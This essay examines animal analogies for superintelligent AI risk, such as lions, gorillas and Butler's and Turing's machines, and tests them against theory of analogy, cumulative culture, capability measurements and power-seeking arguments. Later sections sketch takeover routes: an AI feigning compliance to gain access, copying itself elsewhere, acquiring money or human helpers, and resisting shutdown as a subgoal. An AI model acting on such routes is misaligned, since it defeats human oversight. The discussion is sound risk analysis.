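# Comparing AI and humans with humans and animals: the lion case, its relatives and their limits

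## The lion case and other comparisons with animals

The lion case is a thought experiment about whether humans should create superintelligent AI. In it, lions once had the power to decide whether humans would ever exist, and the question is what they should have chosen. Humans are slower and weaker than lions but far better at thinking, and today people largely decide where lions live and how many of them there are. Anyone who feels that the lions would have been foolish to say yes has to explain why humans shouldn't also refuse to create something that thinks far better than they do.

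A superintelligence, in this argument, is an AI system much more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to popularize the term, includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among those tasks. His definition leaves open whether the system would have any experiences. Nobody has built a superintelligence yet, so nobody can observe how one treats people. Since at least 1863, writers have instead reasoned about machines from how people treat less intelligent animals.

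### The argument step by step

The story contains two arguments, which are easier to tell apart once the steps are on the page:

1. Humans are far more capable than lions at nearly all cognitive tasks.
2. That ability gave humans power over lions.
3. Humans used the power for ends of their own, and lions lost most of their land and numbers as a result.
4. Once humans had the power, lions could not take it back.
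5. A superintelligence would be as far above humans as humans are above lions, and greater ability would again lead to power, and power to loss.
6. So a superintelligence would probably gain power over humans and leave them with losses that they could not reverse.
7. Anyone who can foresee such losses ought not to create the being that will cause them, so the lions ought to have refused.
8. So humans ought not to create a superintelligence.

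Steps 1 to 6 are a prediction about what a superintelligence would do to us, while steps 7 and 8 are a judgement about whether creating one is right. Someone can accept the prediction but reject the judgement, for example because they think that everything humans have made and felt outweighs what the lions lost. In that case the lions would have been wrong to refuse, even if refusing looked sensible to them. Someone else may think that the lions should have said no but see no reason to stop building AI, because they doubt that AI would be to us what we are to lions. The "ought" in step 7 is also ambiguous, since what was prudent for the lions may differ from what was right once everyone's interests count.

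Step 3 omits the most, because cleverness explains what humans could do to lions but not why they wanted to do it. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks opinions about AI risk down into chains of reasoning. One pessimistic chain, used by four speakers, rests on the gap in intelligence alone. In this chain, AI passes the human level, and a vastly more intelligent entity can model, predict and exploit less intelligent ones, so humans cannot control it or bargain with it, and the imbalance exposes them to abuse. Twelve speakers used a chain that starts from goals, in which a very capable system pursues ends at odds with human welfare, gathers resources and protects itself, and so pushes humanity aside. The lion case needs part of this second chain, because lions lost their land to people who wanted it for other purposes.

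Control and alignment, two ideas from AI safety, describe what might protect the weaker party. Control is the power to decide what another party does and to stop or correct it. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers, or humanity, intend or value. A house cat has very little control over its owner, but it does well because the owner wants it fed and healthy, which is something like alignment. The lions in the story have neither protection. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said on a World Economic Forum podcast that keeping control of AI more capable than people would mean having to "retain power over something more powerful than you forever". *AGI Analogies* (2018), a short essay, gives up on control and relies on alignment. It imagines an amoral person who argues so well that no court ever convicts them. The law cannot restrain such a person, so everyone's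 safety depends on what the person cares about. The essay concludes that people must decide what that should be before the super-arguer exists and can talk them out of it.

The lions cannot go back on their choice. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought which holds that humans likewise can never regain control of a superintelligence, or change its goals, if they activate it before solving alignment. On that view, the human choice looks much like the lions', because both must be made once and in advance. The two seem less alike if people can build systems only slightly more capable than they are and correct mistakes as they go.

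### Gorillas, ants, owls and the rest

The lions can only say yes or no, but a close variant of the lion case, from online discussion of AI risk, gives the animals an extra option. Past generations of animals could have prevented factory farming and much deforestation by either stopping humans from becoming so intelligent or making sure that humans valued animal welfare. Now they can do neither, because humans are too powerful. An obvious objection is that animals never created humans. A defender of the comparison can answer that AI developers do not fully create their systems either, because they search through possible neural networks, keep what scores well in training, and do not know how the result works inside.

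With other animals the question usually changes.

The gorilla comparison is about power. Russell's gorilla problem is whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside much more intelligent machines, and the second species argument is similarly based on humanity's rule over other species. Campanella (2024) gives a version very close to the lion case. In his account, the ancestors of modern gorillas gave rise by pure chance to the human lineage about ten million years ago, and so to a physically inferior but intellectually superior species that marginalised them. The lion case adds a decision, which those apes never made and which could be a bad one.

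The comparison with chimpanzees illustrates a narrower point, that a small change can have a large effect. *Superintelligence FAQ*, an explainer that draws loosely on Bostrom's book, notes that modest differences between chimpanzee and human brains accompany an enormous difference in what the two species have achieved.

Writers usually use ants to illustrate indifference, since few people hate ants but builders pave over their nests anyway. The neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris has speculated that a superintelligence would treat human beings "like ants", and Landgrebe and Smith complain that he does so without asking what intelligence is or how anyone could engineer it in a machine. Writers also use ants to pose a puzzle about alignment. If ants had been able to shape human goals in their own favour, could they have said what they wanted, given that they cannot conceive of most of what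 humans can do? Ants also appear as possible trading partners, as do horses, which writers use to ask whether people would keep any economic use once machines do their work better.

The fable that opens Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is about the order in which to do things. A flock of sparrows decides that an owl could help them build nests and watch for the cat, and sets out to find an owl egg or chick. One sparrow asks whether they should first work out how to tame an owl. The others reply that finding an egg is hard enough and that taming can wait. Bostrom leaves the fable unfinished. The sparrows choose to bring an owl home, so their position is closer to that of AI developers than any real lion's was.

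*AGI Analogies* uses two cats to illustrate surprise. The cats agree to sit still, and a person breaks their agreement with a laser pointer. No cat would think of this method, and the two cats would not even recognise it as an attack.

The conclusions drawn from these stories depend a good deal on the choice of animal. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025), which takes human treatment of animals as a model for how a superintelligence might treat people, stresses how inconsistent that treatment is. People bred dogs, sheep and horses to suit their own needs. They treat pets almost as persons and livestock as tools of industry, and they protect laboratory animals by regulation while justifying their suffering by the knowledge gained. A comparison with spaniels will therefore lead to a different forecast from a comparison with broiler chickens. Lions fall somewhere in between,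 as wild animals that people admire but find dangerous to live beside. Their fate alone can't show how more capable beings treat less capable ones in general.

Writers also make the comparison the other way round, with the AI as the animal. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* collects 55 analogies for AI and groups "animal" with "tool" and "slave" among the ways humans might relate to an AI system. A separate entry, "Next evolutionary stage or successor", is nearer to the lion case. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) makes a similar division. It lists relations between humans and animals as one of several partial analogies for the moral relation between a superintelligence and people, along with parents and children, extraterrestrials, and biologically enhanced humans. But when it sorts existing ethics by level of sentience,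 it groups animal ethics with AI systems *below* the human level. For systems far above that level, it finds only a very small amount of work on advanced alien civilisations.

### Butler, Turing and Vinge

Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* is a letter that a Christchurch newspaper printed on 13 June 1863, less than four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, describes machines as a new kingdom of life descended from the lever. In his account, machines are selected for their usefulness to people, as plants and animals are selected by nature. "We are ourselves creating our own successors," he writes, and in time people will be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". He expects people to be comfortable in that position, because they on the whole treat their horses, dogs, cattle and sheep with great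 kindness, and he thinks machines will treat people the same way as long as they need people to breed, feed and mend them. He recognizes that this dependence will end if machines become able to reproduce without help, and that the kind treatment could end with it.

Butler then reverses his position in the letter and calls for "war to the death" against every machine. He was at least half joking, but he had already separated the two questions in the lion case. He predicted that humans would be better off under the machines than in their "present wild state", but judged that they would still be slaves.

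His novel *Erewhon* (1872) gives the argument to a fictional scholar whose book persuades a whole country to destroy its machines. The scholar's version is gloomier than the letter's. He fears that people will come to rank as far below machines as the beasts of the field rank below people, and he hopes for kind treatment from masters who will "rule us with a rod of iron, but they will not eat us". People sometimes attribute that line to the 1863 letter, which contains only a plainer remark that machines cannot kill and eat us as we do sheep.

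Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, returned to the subject twice in 1951. In *Can digital computers think?*, a talk broadcast on the BBC Third Programme on 15 May, he asked where people would be if a machine came to think more intelligently than they do. Even if people stayed in control, for example by cutting the power at critical moments, he thought that the species ought to "feel greatly humbled". He compared this with the possibility that the pig or the rat might supersede us. Nobody worries about that, he said, because people have lived with pigs and rats for so long without seeing them grow much cleverer. Unlike Butler, whose comparison used animals as servants, Turing treated them as possible rivals. Turing thought that pigs and rats would need several million years to overtake us, but that machines, if they did so at all, would almost certainly do so within a thousand.

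Turing ends *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), also a radio talk, by saying that people should expect machines at some stage "to take control, in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's Erewhon". He argues, without mentioning animals, that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", would not die, and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made several comparisons with animals in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He started from the statistician I. J. Good's 1960s claim that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge doubted that it would be docile, and wrote that it would not be humanity's tool "any more than humans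 are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees". Later he considered how bad a world after humans might be and told the reader to "think of the different ways we relate to animals". He found some of the cruder physical abuses implausible. He was more troubled that minds equivalent to ours might end up as components in larger systems, some of them doing nothing but signal processing. He contrasted this with Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", that you should treat your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you, but admitted that most of his friends did not believe in it, because nobody can easily say what the stronger party gains by it.

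Vinge also distinguishes two gaps that the lion case combines. He calls a mind like ours running a million times faster weakly superhuman. Strong superhumanity would be a difference in kind, like the one between dogs and humans. A dog's mind running at very high speed may never reach a human insight, even after the equivalent of a thousand years of dog life. Humans exceed lions in the strong sense, but a system could meet the definition of a superintelligence while exceeding humans mainly in speed. If people had time to read such a system's plans, they might understand them far better than lions understand a fence.

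### Testing the analogy

An argument from analogy reasons from a familiar source case to a less familiar target case. In the lion case, the source is humans and lions, and the target is AI and humans. The psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding across two sets of elements, whether or not the elements themselves are alike. The lion analogy can therefore hold even though a data centre looks nothing like a person, as long as both cases share the pattern in which one party exceeds another, gains power over it and takes what it has.

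Having many similarities is not enough to make an analogy strong. Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes Thomas Reid's 1785 argument that other planets might hold living creatures because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. These similarities are real, but John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected the argument because people knew too little about the other planets to say what else might matter to life.

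The philosopher of science Mary Hesse sorted the features in an analogy into three groups, using a scheme that goes back to John Maynard Keynes. The *positive* analogy consists of features known to hold in both cases, and the *negative* analogy of features known to hold in one but not the other. The *neutral* analogy consists of known features of the source that are not yet known to have or lack a counterpart in the target. The argument's conclusion starts out in this third group. Hesse also required that the shared features be causally connected with the feature the argument carries over, and that no known difference affect the essential causes. An old comparison between heat and a flowing fluid failed her test once physicists found that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids.

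Bartha thinks that Hesse's conditions are broadly right but too strict, and he replaces them with two of his own. First, the shared features must be clearly connected, in the source, to the further feature that the argument projects onto the target. Second, there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, and no critical difference that would prevent it. In his example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, which suggests that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. To judge this suggestion, Bartha would list the assumptions of the proof about rectangles and check whether any of them fails in three dimensions.

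The lion case has a history but no proof, so the history must show how humans' greater intelligence led to the lions' loss. Stating both facts does not establish that connection. The account must be detailed enough that one can check each part of it against AI. The table sorts the links in that account, along with two differences that bear on them.

| Link or difference | Humans and lions | AI and humans | Kind of analogy |
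|---|---|---|---|
| The stronger party has far greater cognitive ability | True of humans | True of a superintelligence by definition | Positive |
| Ability brings power | Humans gained power over lions, but tools, numbers and shared knowledge may explain part of it | The system would have to turn skill at tasks into power over people who may resist | Neutral |
| Power brings loss to the weaker party | People wanted land and safe livestock, and lions stood in the way | Depends on what the system pursues and what it needs | Neutral |
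| The weaker party cannot undo the outcome | Lions had no means of doing so | People might keep the means to stop or correct the system | Neutral |
| The weaker party makes the stronger | False of real lions, who get a choice only in the story | People build, train and test AI systems | Negative |
| The two parties share a biology | Both are mammals with evolved drives | No shared biology or kinship; AI could copy and modify itself | Negative |
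| Foreseeable loss makes creation wrong | Depends on whose interests count | Depends on the same, including any interests of the AI | A moral claim, which no factual likeness can establish |

How much the neutral entries weaken the argument depends on its purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses in which an analogy can make a conclusion "plausible". It may raise the conclusion's probability, or it may only show that the conclusion deserves investigation. Darwin claimed only a "very slight degree" of probability for natural selection from its likeness to domestic breeding, and then looked for facts that it would explain. The lion case can justify investigation even with several neutral entries, because one clear instance of a more capable species overpowering a less capable one is reason enough to ask whether it could happen again. It cannot show how probable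 that is, and anyone who moves straight from lions to a high probability of human ruin has ignored the neutral entries.

Some differences between AI and humans weaken the lion case, while others strengthen it. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) points out that humans share a basic biology, many needs and hazards, and similar evolved drives with other animals. AI systems will not have animal-like kinship ties or age as most animals do, and they could replicate their minds easily and improve them rapidly. If people displaced lions because both needed space and food, a system with no hunger and no offspring might have less cause to displace anyone, unless its goals gave it some other use for the same resources. But humans took many generations to become numerous, and a system that can replicate itself would not have to wait, which makes the step from ability to power look easier for AI than it was for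 us.

The rest of the prediction depends on that step, because without power the stronger party can neither impose the losses nor make them permanent. Brock (2026) criticises the step in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*. The essay discusses a 2015 radio interview in which Bostrom said that intelligence accounts for human power over other animals, and that machines exceeding human intelligence could likewise be very powerful relative to us. Brock asks which properties of the animal the speaker is attributing to the software, and how anyone established them. He writes that the gorilla gives listeners "a picture of helplessness", when they need an account of what the machine can accomplish and how that becomes power over people who oppose it. Bartha's first condition requires the same account for the lion case, covering exactly what humans had that lions lacked and how that gave humans control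 of the land.

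## Whether intelligence gives one species power over another

### The gorilla problem and the second species argument

Russell's gorilla problem and the second species argument both depend on inferring power from ability. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell writes that gorillas, whose ancestors were also ours, now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow", a passage quoted in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024). He does not want humans to end up in the same position with machines. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* uses "gorilla problem" for a situation in which a system is at least as smart as the smartest human in every domain, its goal conflicts with what almost everyone prefers, and nobody can change that goal or shut the system down. The last condition already assumes most of what the comparison is meant to establish. If nobody can correct a system or switch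 it off, people have lost control of it, and how they lost it still needs to be explained.

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo tries to explain this. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle a wide range of tasks about as well as people can. Human intelligence, he argues, lets us coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology, and so control the world more than any other species does. AI systems will eventually surpass us at the kinds of task by which we keep that control. If they don't want to obey us, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. He then breaks the argument into four claims, and holds that without a concerted effort at prevention there is a significant chance that all of them come true:

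1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will be misaligned, so that they aim at outcomes people don't want and trade off against what people do want.
4. The development of such AIs will lead to them gaining control of humanity's future.

Ngo is most confident in the first claim, then the fourth, then the third, then the second, in each case assuming that the earlier claims are true. He therefore has less doubt about the fourth claim, which the gorilla comparison is mostly about, than about the claim that AIs will have large goals. He concedes that his arguments about goals may rely too much on thinking of AIs as people. He also makes the fourth claim depend on circumstances that gorillas never had any part in: how fast AI develops, how transparent the systems are, how tightly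 people constrain them in use, and how well people cooperate politically and economically.

AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), a wiki page by Katja Grace and two colleagues, gives a more compact version. Its first premise is that humans dominate other species mainly because of superior cognitive abilities. Dominance here means that when people and animals want the same land for different uses, people tend to get their way. The second premise is that a new "species" with better cognitive abilities than ours would take control of the future away from humans, and that the future would then be worth only a small part of what it could have been. The third premise is that AI will be that species.

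The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom AI Impacts quotes, argues that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and that this is scary. He calls the argument "very far from airtight logic" but likes it as an intuition pump, a story designed to bring out an intuition without proving it. That is a fair use of the story, but its premise already describes the AGIs as more *powerful* than humans, so it doesn't address whether greater intelligence would give them that power.

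### Whether cleverer animals dominate

If intelligence generally produced dominance, more intelligent animals ought to dominate less intelligent ones even where no humans are involved. AI Impacts offers elephants and moths as a counterexample, since elephants are much more intelligent but it is hard to find any sense in which they have dominated moths. The counterexample is fairly weak, because elephants and moths rarely want the same thing, and the relevant kind of dominance only shows up in a conflict.

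Chimpanzees and leopards are a better test. They live in some of the same forests, and leopards eat chimpanzees. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a short forum essay whose author claims no expertise, points out that chimpanzees don't rule the lions and leopards they live among, quite often die when they meet them, and don't reshape their surroundings much for their own purposes. The essay objects that people who compare AI with humans and chimpanzees are generalising from a sample of one. Its author knows of no pattern in which smarter animals are safe from less smart ones, wipe out the ones that threaten them, or control the local ecosystem.

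Humans have overpowered gorillas, wolves, elephants, lions and thousands of other species, but counting each as a separate case does not help to separate intelligence from other possible causes, because humans are the winner every time. Their other peculiar traits, such as hands that can throw or a throat that can speak, were present in every one of those contests too.

The essay suggests that humans gained power over chimpanzees less by being the smarter animal than by crossing a threshold that no other animal has crossed. It treats whether there is another threshold above us as an open question, and finds no reason to be, say, 90% confident that there is one.

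AI Impacts also gives the example of a calculator, which is better at arithmetic than any human but has no power over people. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), lists a version of this among the arguments that hardly merit refutation. He responds in more detail to Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, who argued that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for strings of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, humans would then not be smarter than chimpanzees, but chimpanzees would still be subject to human power.

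Russell is right that the stronger party need not be better at everything, but his reply leaves open which abilities matter for power. Humans can lose to chimpanzees at remembering digits and still decide whether chimpanzees survive, so some abilities matter and others don't. Ngo's answer is coordination and technology. A superintelligence would be far better than people at the thinking that both require, because it is by definition better at nearly all cognitive tasks, so the calculator is not a counterexample to the claim about superintelligence. It does show that an AI system can be superhuman at many things before the gorilla comparison applies to it.

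### Choosing the comparison

Some critics think people choose these animals for effect. Someone who compares training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee or a lion cub could have chosen a golden retriever instead. The chimpanzee shows that a creature can seem friendly while it is small and hurt people later, but not how likely that is with AI. The retriever would leave the opposite impression on equally little evidence. These critics accept analogies as a way to explain or illustrate an idea. To support a forecast, they say, the speaker should gather every relevant case, including those that weaken the speaker's argument, and count how often each outcome occurs in this collection, which forecasters call a reference class.

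How often the more intelligent party gains power over the other depends on which cases are counted. If every species that humans have overpowered counts as a case, the more intelligent party nearly always wins. If humans count only once, there is one clear win and a long list of animals whose intelligence brought them no such position. Bostrom, in a 2015 talk that AI Impacts quotes, mentions Neanderthals alongside chimpanzees, but Neanderthals are an awkward case because their brains were about as large as ours. Including clever officials who serve less clever ministers would lower the rate further. The rate can come out near 100% or near zero, and it is hard to decide which cases belong without already having a view about what made humans powerful. The demand for a reference class is therefore reasonable, but meeting it still requires an argument about causes.

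The critics base their own predictions on present trends. Companies train AI systems on human writing, shape them deliberately, inspect them, and keep the ones that customers like, so future systems may develop within human society rather than arrive like an alien species. Others reply that this is also reasoning by comparison, because it assumes that future systems will resemble today's. They add that calling the extrapolation "straightforward" hides a choice about which trends to extend and whether those trends will change.

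Present AI systems are surely closer evidence about future ones than gorillas are. But the lion case is about systems much more capable than people, and no present trend has reached that stage. One sensible suggestion from this exchange is to present a rival analogy alongside one's own and explain where AI lies between them.

### Cumulative culture

Human history is stronger evidence than elephants against the premise that intelligence gives one species power over another. David Chapman argues in *Better without AI*, quoted by a commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. The technologies that made humans more powerful began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, and he thinks the huge gains since the industrial revolution almost certainly did not come from any rise in inborn intelligence.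 If he is even roughly right, humans became far more powerful without much change in their brains.

The change was in what people knew how to do. In cumulative culture, people learn from one another, make small improvements and pass the result on, until the group knows far more than any member could have worked out alone. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* that this process, more than raw problem-solving, separates humans from chimpanzees. Commenters on the forum essay summarise his evidence. Chimpanzees outperform people on some tests of working memory and reaction speed, and at games in which the best strategy is to randomise one's moves. Humans are unusually good at copying what someone shows them. European explorers repeatedly died in places where local hunter-gatherers lived well, because the explorers lacked local knowledge and could not invent it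 in time. Some isolated peoples lost the ability to make complex things such as boats after their numbers fell too low, although their brains had presumably not changed.

Henrich also describes a feedback loop between culture and brain size. Once people could cook and grind their food, they could manage with smaller stomachs and support larger brains. Larger brains made them better at learning from others, which gave them more culture. The added culture then made large brains even more useful.

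A lone human may therefore do worse than a lone chimpanzee. Most people alive today would soon die if dropped without help into the environment of their distant ancestors, whereas a chimpanzee in its own forest already knows what to eat. One commenter with a physics degree admits to not knowing how to make bronze or a stone tool. A single unarmed person on the savanna is no threat to lions, which lost their land to large groups of people with weapons and livestock.

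Another commenter goes further and claims that an individual human and an individual chimpanzee are about equally intelligent, so culture explains the whole difference in power. This can't be right, because a chimpanzee brought up in a human household hears the same conversations as the children but does not go on to learn engineering. Taking in a culture is itself a rare cognitive ability, although elephants and killer whales pass some habits on to their young. The better conclusion is that human brains made cumulative culture possible, and that this culture, over a very long time, gave humans power over other animals.

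Defenders of the gorilla comparison already accept some of this. Ngo mentions complex societies in his first statement of the argument. In *How to Avoid the Fate of the Gorilla*, Cocke (2026) repeats Bostrom's remark that the fate of gorillas depends more on humans than on gorillas, and says the apes would have no chance if we turned on them because of our intelligence and our ability to coordinate. If power also depends on coordination, a clever AI system on its own might be in the position of the physicist who can't make bronze. To be in humanity's position, it would need other systems to work with, a way of passing on what they learn, and tools that act on the world.

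### Whether AI systems can accumulate knowledge

AI systems have some advantages over people in preserving and spreading expertise. Training a human expert takes 20 or 30 years, and the expertise is lost when the expert dies. Once a company has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its computers allow, and every copy starts with everything the first one had. Ngo expects this replication to matter a great deal in the move from human-level AI to superintelligence, along with cultural learning among many AGIs and recursive improvement, in which AIs help to build better AIs. One commenter on the forum essay adds that a system with expert knowledge of every field would not have to wait years for a result in one field to reach the people who could use it in another.

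What one copy of an AI learns in the middle of a task reaches the other copies only if it goes into shared notes, shared code or later training. This limits how the copies share knowledge, but much less than the need for apprenticeship limits people.

Language models also learn from a large part of what humans have written, so they did not have to build up that knowledge slowly, as our ancestors did. One of the commenters doubts that such a model could have done very much if someone in 1950 had magically had the computers and code to train it but no internet to train it on. On this view, much of what looks like intelligence in AI is human culture, absorbed faster than any human could absorb it.

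Chimpanzees never had access to what humans knew, but people can read what AI systems write, as long as the systems use languages and code that people understand. When an AI system finds a new proof or drug, humanity has it too. Some commenters conclude that AI can't be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees. They argue that a species either accumulates knowledge or doesn't, and that humans already do, so AI could only do it faster.

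However, speed may be enough. One person in the discussion imagines waking up for one day each month while everyone else carries on as usual, and expects to be lost within a few of those days. The either-or argument also leaves out colonial conquest. European colonizers and the peoples they conquered were all human and all had cumulative culture, so no threshold like the one between humans and chimpanzees separated them. Yet a lead of a few centuries in ships and guns, together with disease, gave the Europeans power over the peoples they conquered.

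### How capable AI agents are in late 2026

Measurements of present systems can show only roughly how close AI is to such a lead. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the time humans typically need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. In METR's original chart the horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates the chart with tasks that would take people far longer, and concludes that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworks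 METR's method to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The systems do less well at work that calls for judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, although the newest models come much closer to the required standard than those of a year ago. Results from inside AI companies are uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its trained models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the length of task that models complete 80% of the time in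 company data and in estimates based on METR's benchmark. The benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He attributes the gap to real work being messier than test questions.

For the gorilla comparison, the exact size of these numbers matters less than what they measure and the scales they use. They measure how well agents do tasks that people have chosen for them. OpenAI's September 2026 post *Research acceleration* describes agents that can carry out well-defined research under human direction, while people set the priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. The scales also have no natural unit. As *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues, we can usually tell from a benchmark that one model is better than another, but not how many times better. So no score marks the point at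 which AI exceeds humans by as much as humans exceed lions.

### Whether a capable system would seek power

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who led AI research at Facebook and its successor Meta for years, thinks the whole debate about AI risk mistakenly equates intelligence with dominance. He points out that even among humans, the smartest people are not the ones in charge, and often don't want to be. He argues that some people want to dominate others because evolution made us a social species with hierarchies. Chimpanzees, baboons and wolves have the same drive, while orangutans, which are very clever but not social, lack it. LeCun expects people to design AI systems without this drive, so that the systems will be like brilliant staff who work for a less brilliant politician and don't want to replace him.

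LeCun is right that a system can be intelligent without wanting to dominate, and his opponents rely on the same point. Russell cites Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A self-driving car does not start refusing certain addresses as it becomes a better driver. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence would not necessarily be ambitious or kind.

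Russell replies to LeCun that a system can seek power without any drive to do so. Whatever objective people give it, the system will have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the objective if it is off. Acquiring resources also helps with a very wide range of objectives. Self-preservation and the pursuit of power can therefore arise as *subgoals*, steps toward something else, even if nobody built them in. Human history fits this argument, since people didn't need a wish to dominate lions to displace them.

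The strength of this reply depends on the system's objective. A program that books a flight and then stops has little to gain from controlling an airline, but an agent pursuing open-ended aims over years has much to gain from money, computers and freedom from interference. The reply therefore relies on Ngo's second claim, that AIs will pursue large-scale goals, which is the claim he is least confident in. Ngo also thinks that humans succeeded through a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as through intelligence, so he agrees with LeCun that intelligence alone would not have been enough.

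The comparison with staff is less reassuring than LeCun intends. Officials leave their minister in place partly because of laws, rivals and salaries, and partly because no official is much more capable than everyone else combined. Where those restraints have been weak, subordinates have sometimes taken over. Stalin, for example, became general secretary of the Communist Party in 1922, when the post looked like an administrative job, and used it to take control of the party and the state.

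### How capability becomes power over people who resist

A system that has the ability and a reason to use it must still get its way against people who object, and Brock thinks that users of the gorilla comparison never explain how it would. In his account, they use the word "smarter" for several different claims. They go from being better at a task to being generally smarter, and then to being able to pursue a future of one's own choosing. Each step needs its own evidence. He notes that definitions of intelligence also differ. The AI researcher François Chollet defines it as efficiency in acquiring new skills, while Bostrom means roughly the ability to find effective means to an end. A high score on familiar tasks may be weak evidence of either.

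Brock also insists that a system can select actions that lead to an outcome without caring about the outcome, and that resisting interruption does not prove that it fears death. Both points are true. A chess program, for example, defends its king without being afraid for it. But neither point refutes Russell's argument, which requires only that the system select such actions.

His demand for a mechanism is much harder to dismiss. Defenders argue that people could not simply switch off a superintelligence. Bostrom, in the talk that AI Impacts quotes, asks why the chimpanzees never switched humanity off, and answers that humans are an intelligent adversary who can anticipate threats and plan around them. A superintelligence would be better at this than we are. Russell writes that people can no more "just switch it off" than they can beat AlphaGo, the program that defeated the world's best Go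 players, by putting stones on the right squares.

The comparison with Go leaves out the means an AI would need to gain power outside a game. AlphaGo has as many stones to place as its opponent, and the rules allow the opponent only to play. But anyone in the room could have unplugged it, and skill at Go would not have prevented that. Intelligence could let an AI foresee that someone may cut its power, but to prevent this it would also need means such as a copy running somewhere else, money, or a person willing to help. A full account of how AI could gain power has to include how it would get those means.

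Game theory gives another reason not to assume that the cleverer side wins. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* brings up the Hawk-Dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973 to explain why animals often settle contests without an all-out fight. In the usual version, two animals compete for something worth *V*. Hawks fight, and the loser of a fight loses *C* through injury. Doves give way to Hawks and share with other Doves. If *C* is larger than *V*, neither type takes over, and the population settles where a fraction *V*/*C* are Hawks. If *V* is 2 and *C* is 10, one animal in five is a Hawk.

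This model doesn't include intelligence. In the closely related game of Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other, intelligence can even be a handicap. If one driver visibly locks the steering wheel, a rational opponent's best response is to swerve, so the driver who locked the wheel wins.

The model assumes, however, that a fight does equal harm to both sides. Humans used their intelligence to build up technology that made this untrue of their fights with lions. A man who attacks a lion with a rifle takes much less risk than one with a spear, who is in serious danger, and the lion is more likely to be killed. For AI, the corresponding question is how much a system would lose in a conflict with people. As long as people run the power stations, chip factories and data centres it needs, it would lose a great deal, and even a system much cleverer than we are might do better by giving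 way.

That protection would weaken as people gave AI systems more of this work to do. This is probably the most plausible answer to Brock, because it does not require the system to defeat anyone at the start. People already let software agents write code and handle money because the agents are useful, and each decision to give them more access can make sense by itself. A system with aims of its own could do as it was told while that kept bringing it more responsibility, and people would have little reason to resist until resisting had become difficult. This argument is still only a sketch, and it depends on people failing to notice what the system is aiming at and keeping no way to take the access back.

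## How people displaced lions and now protect them

### Where the lions went

People took most of the lions' land a field at a time, and few of those involved were trying to get rid of lions. Lions once lived across Africa, the Middle East and parts of southern Europe, according to Ewaso Lions' *Global report reveals declining lion populations but there's hope in Kenya*. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the Red List of threatened species, estimated in 2023 that they still occupy about 1.57 million square kilometres, or 7.4% of their historical range. CMS's *Conservation Status of the African Lion*, a page from the United Nations treaty on migratory species, reproduces this assessment, which puts the number of adults and subadults at about 23,000 in Africa and 670 in India. Africa had more than 200,000 wild lions over a century ago and about 90,000 fifty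 years ago, according to Panthera's *Lion*, a fact sheet from a charity for wild cats.

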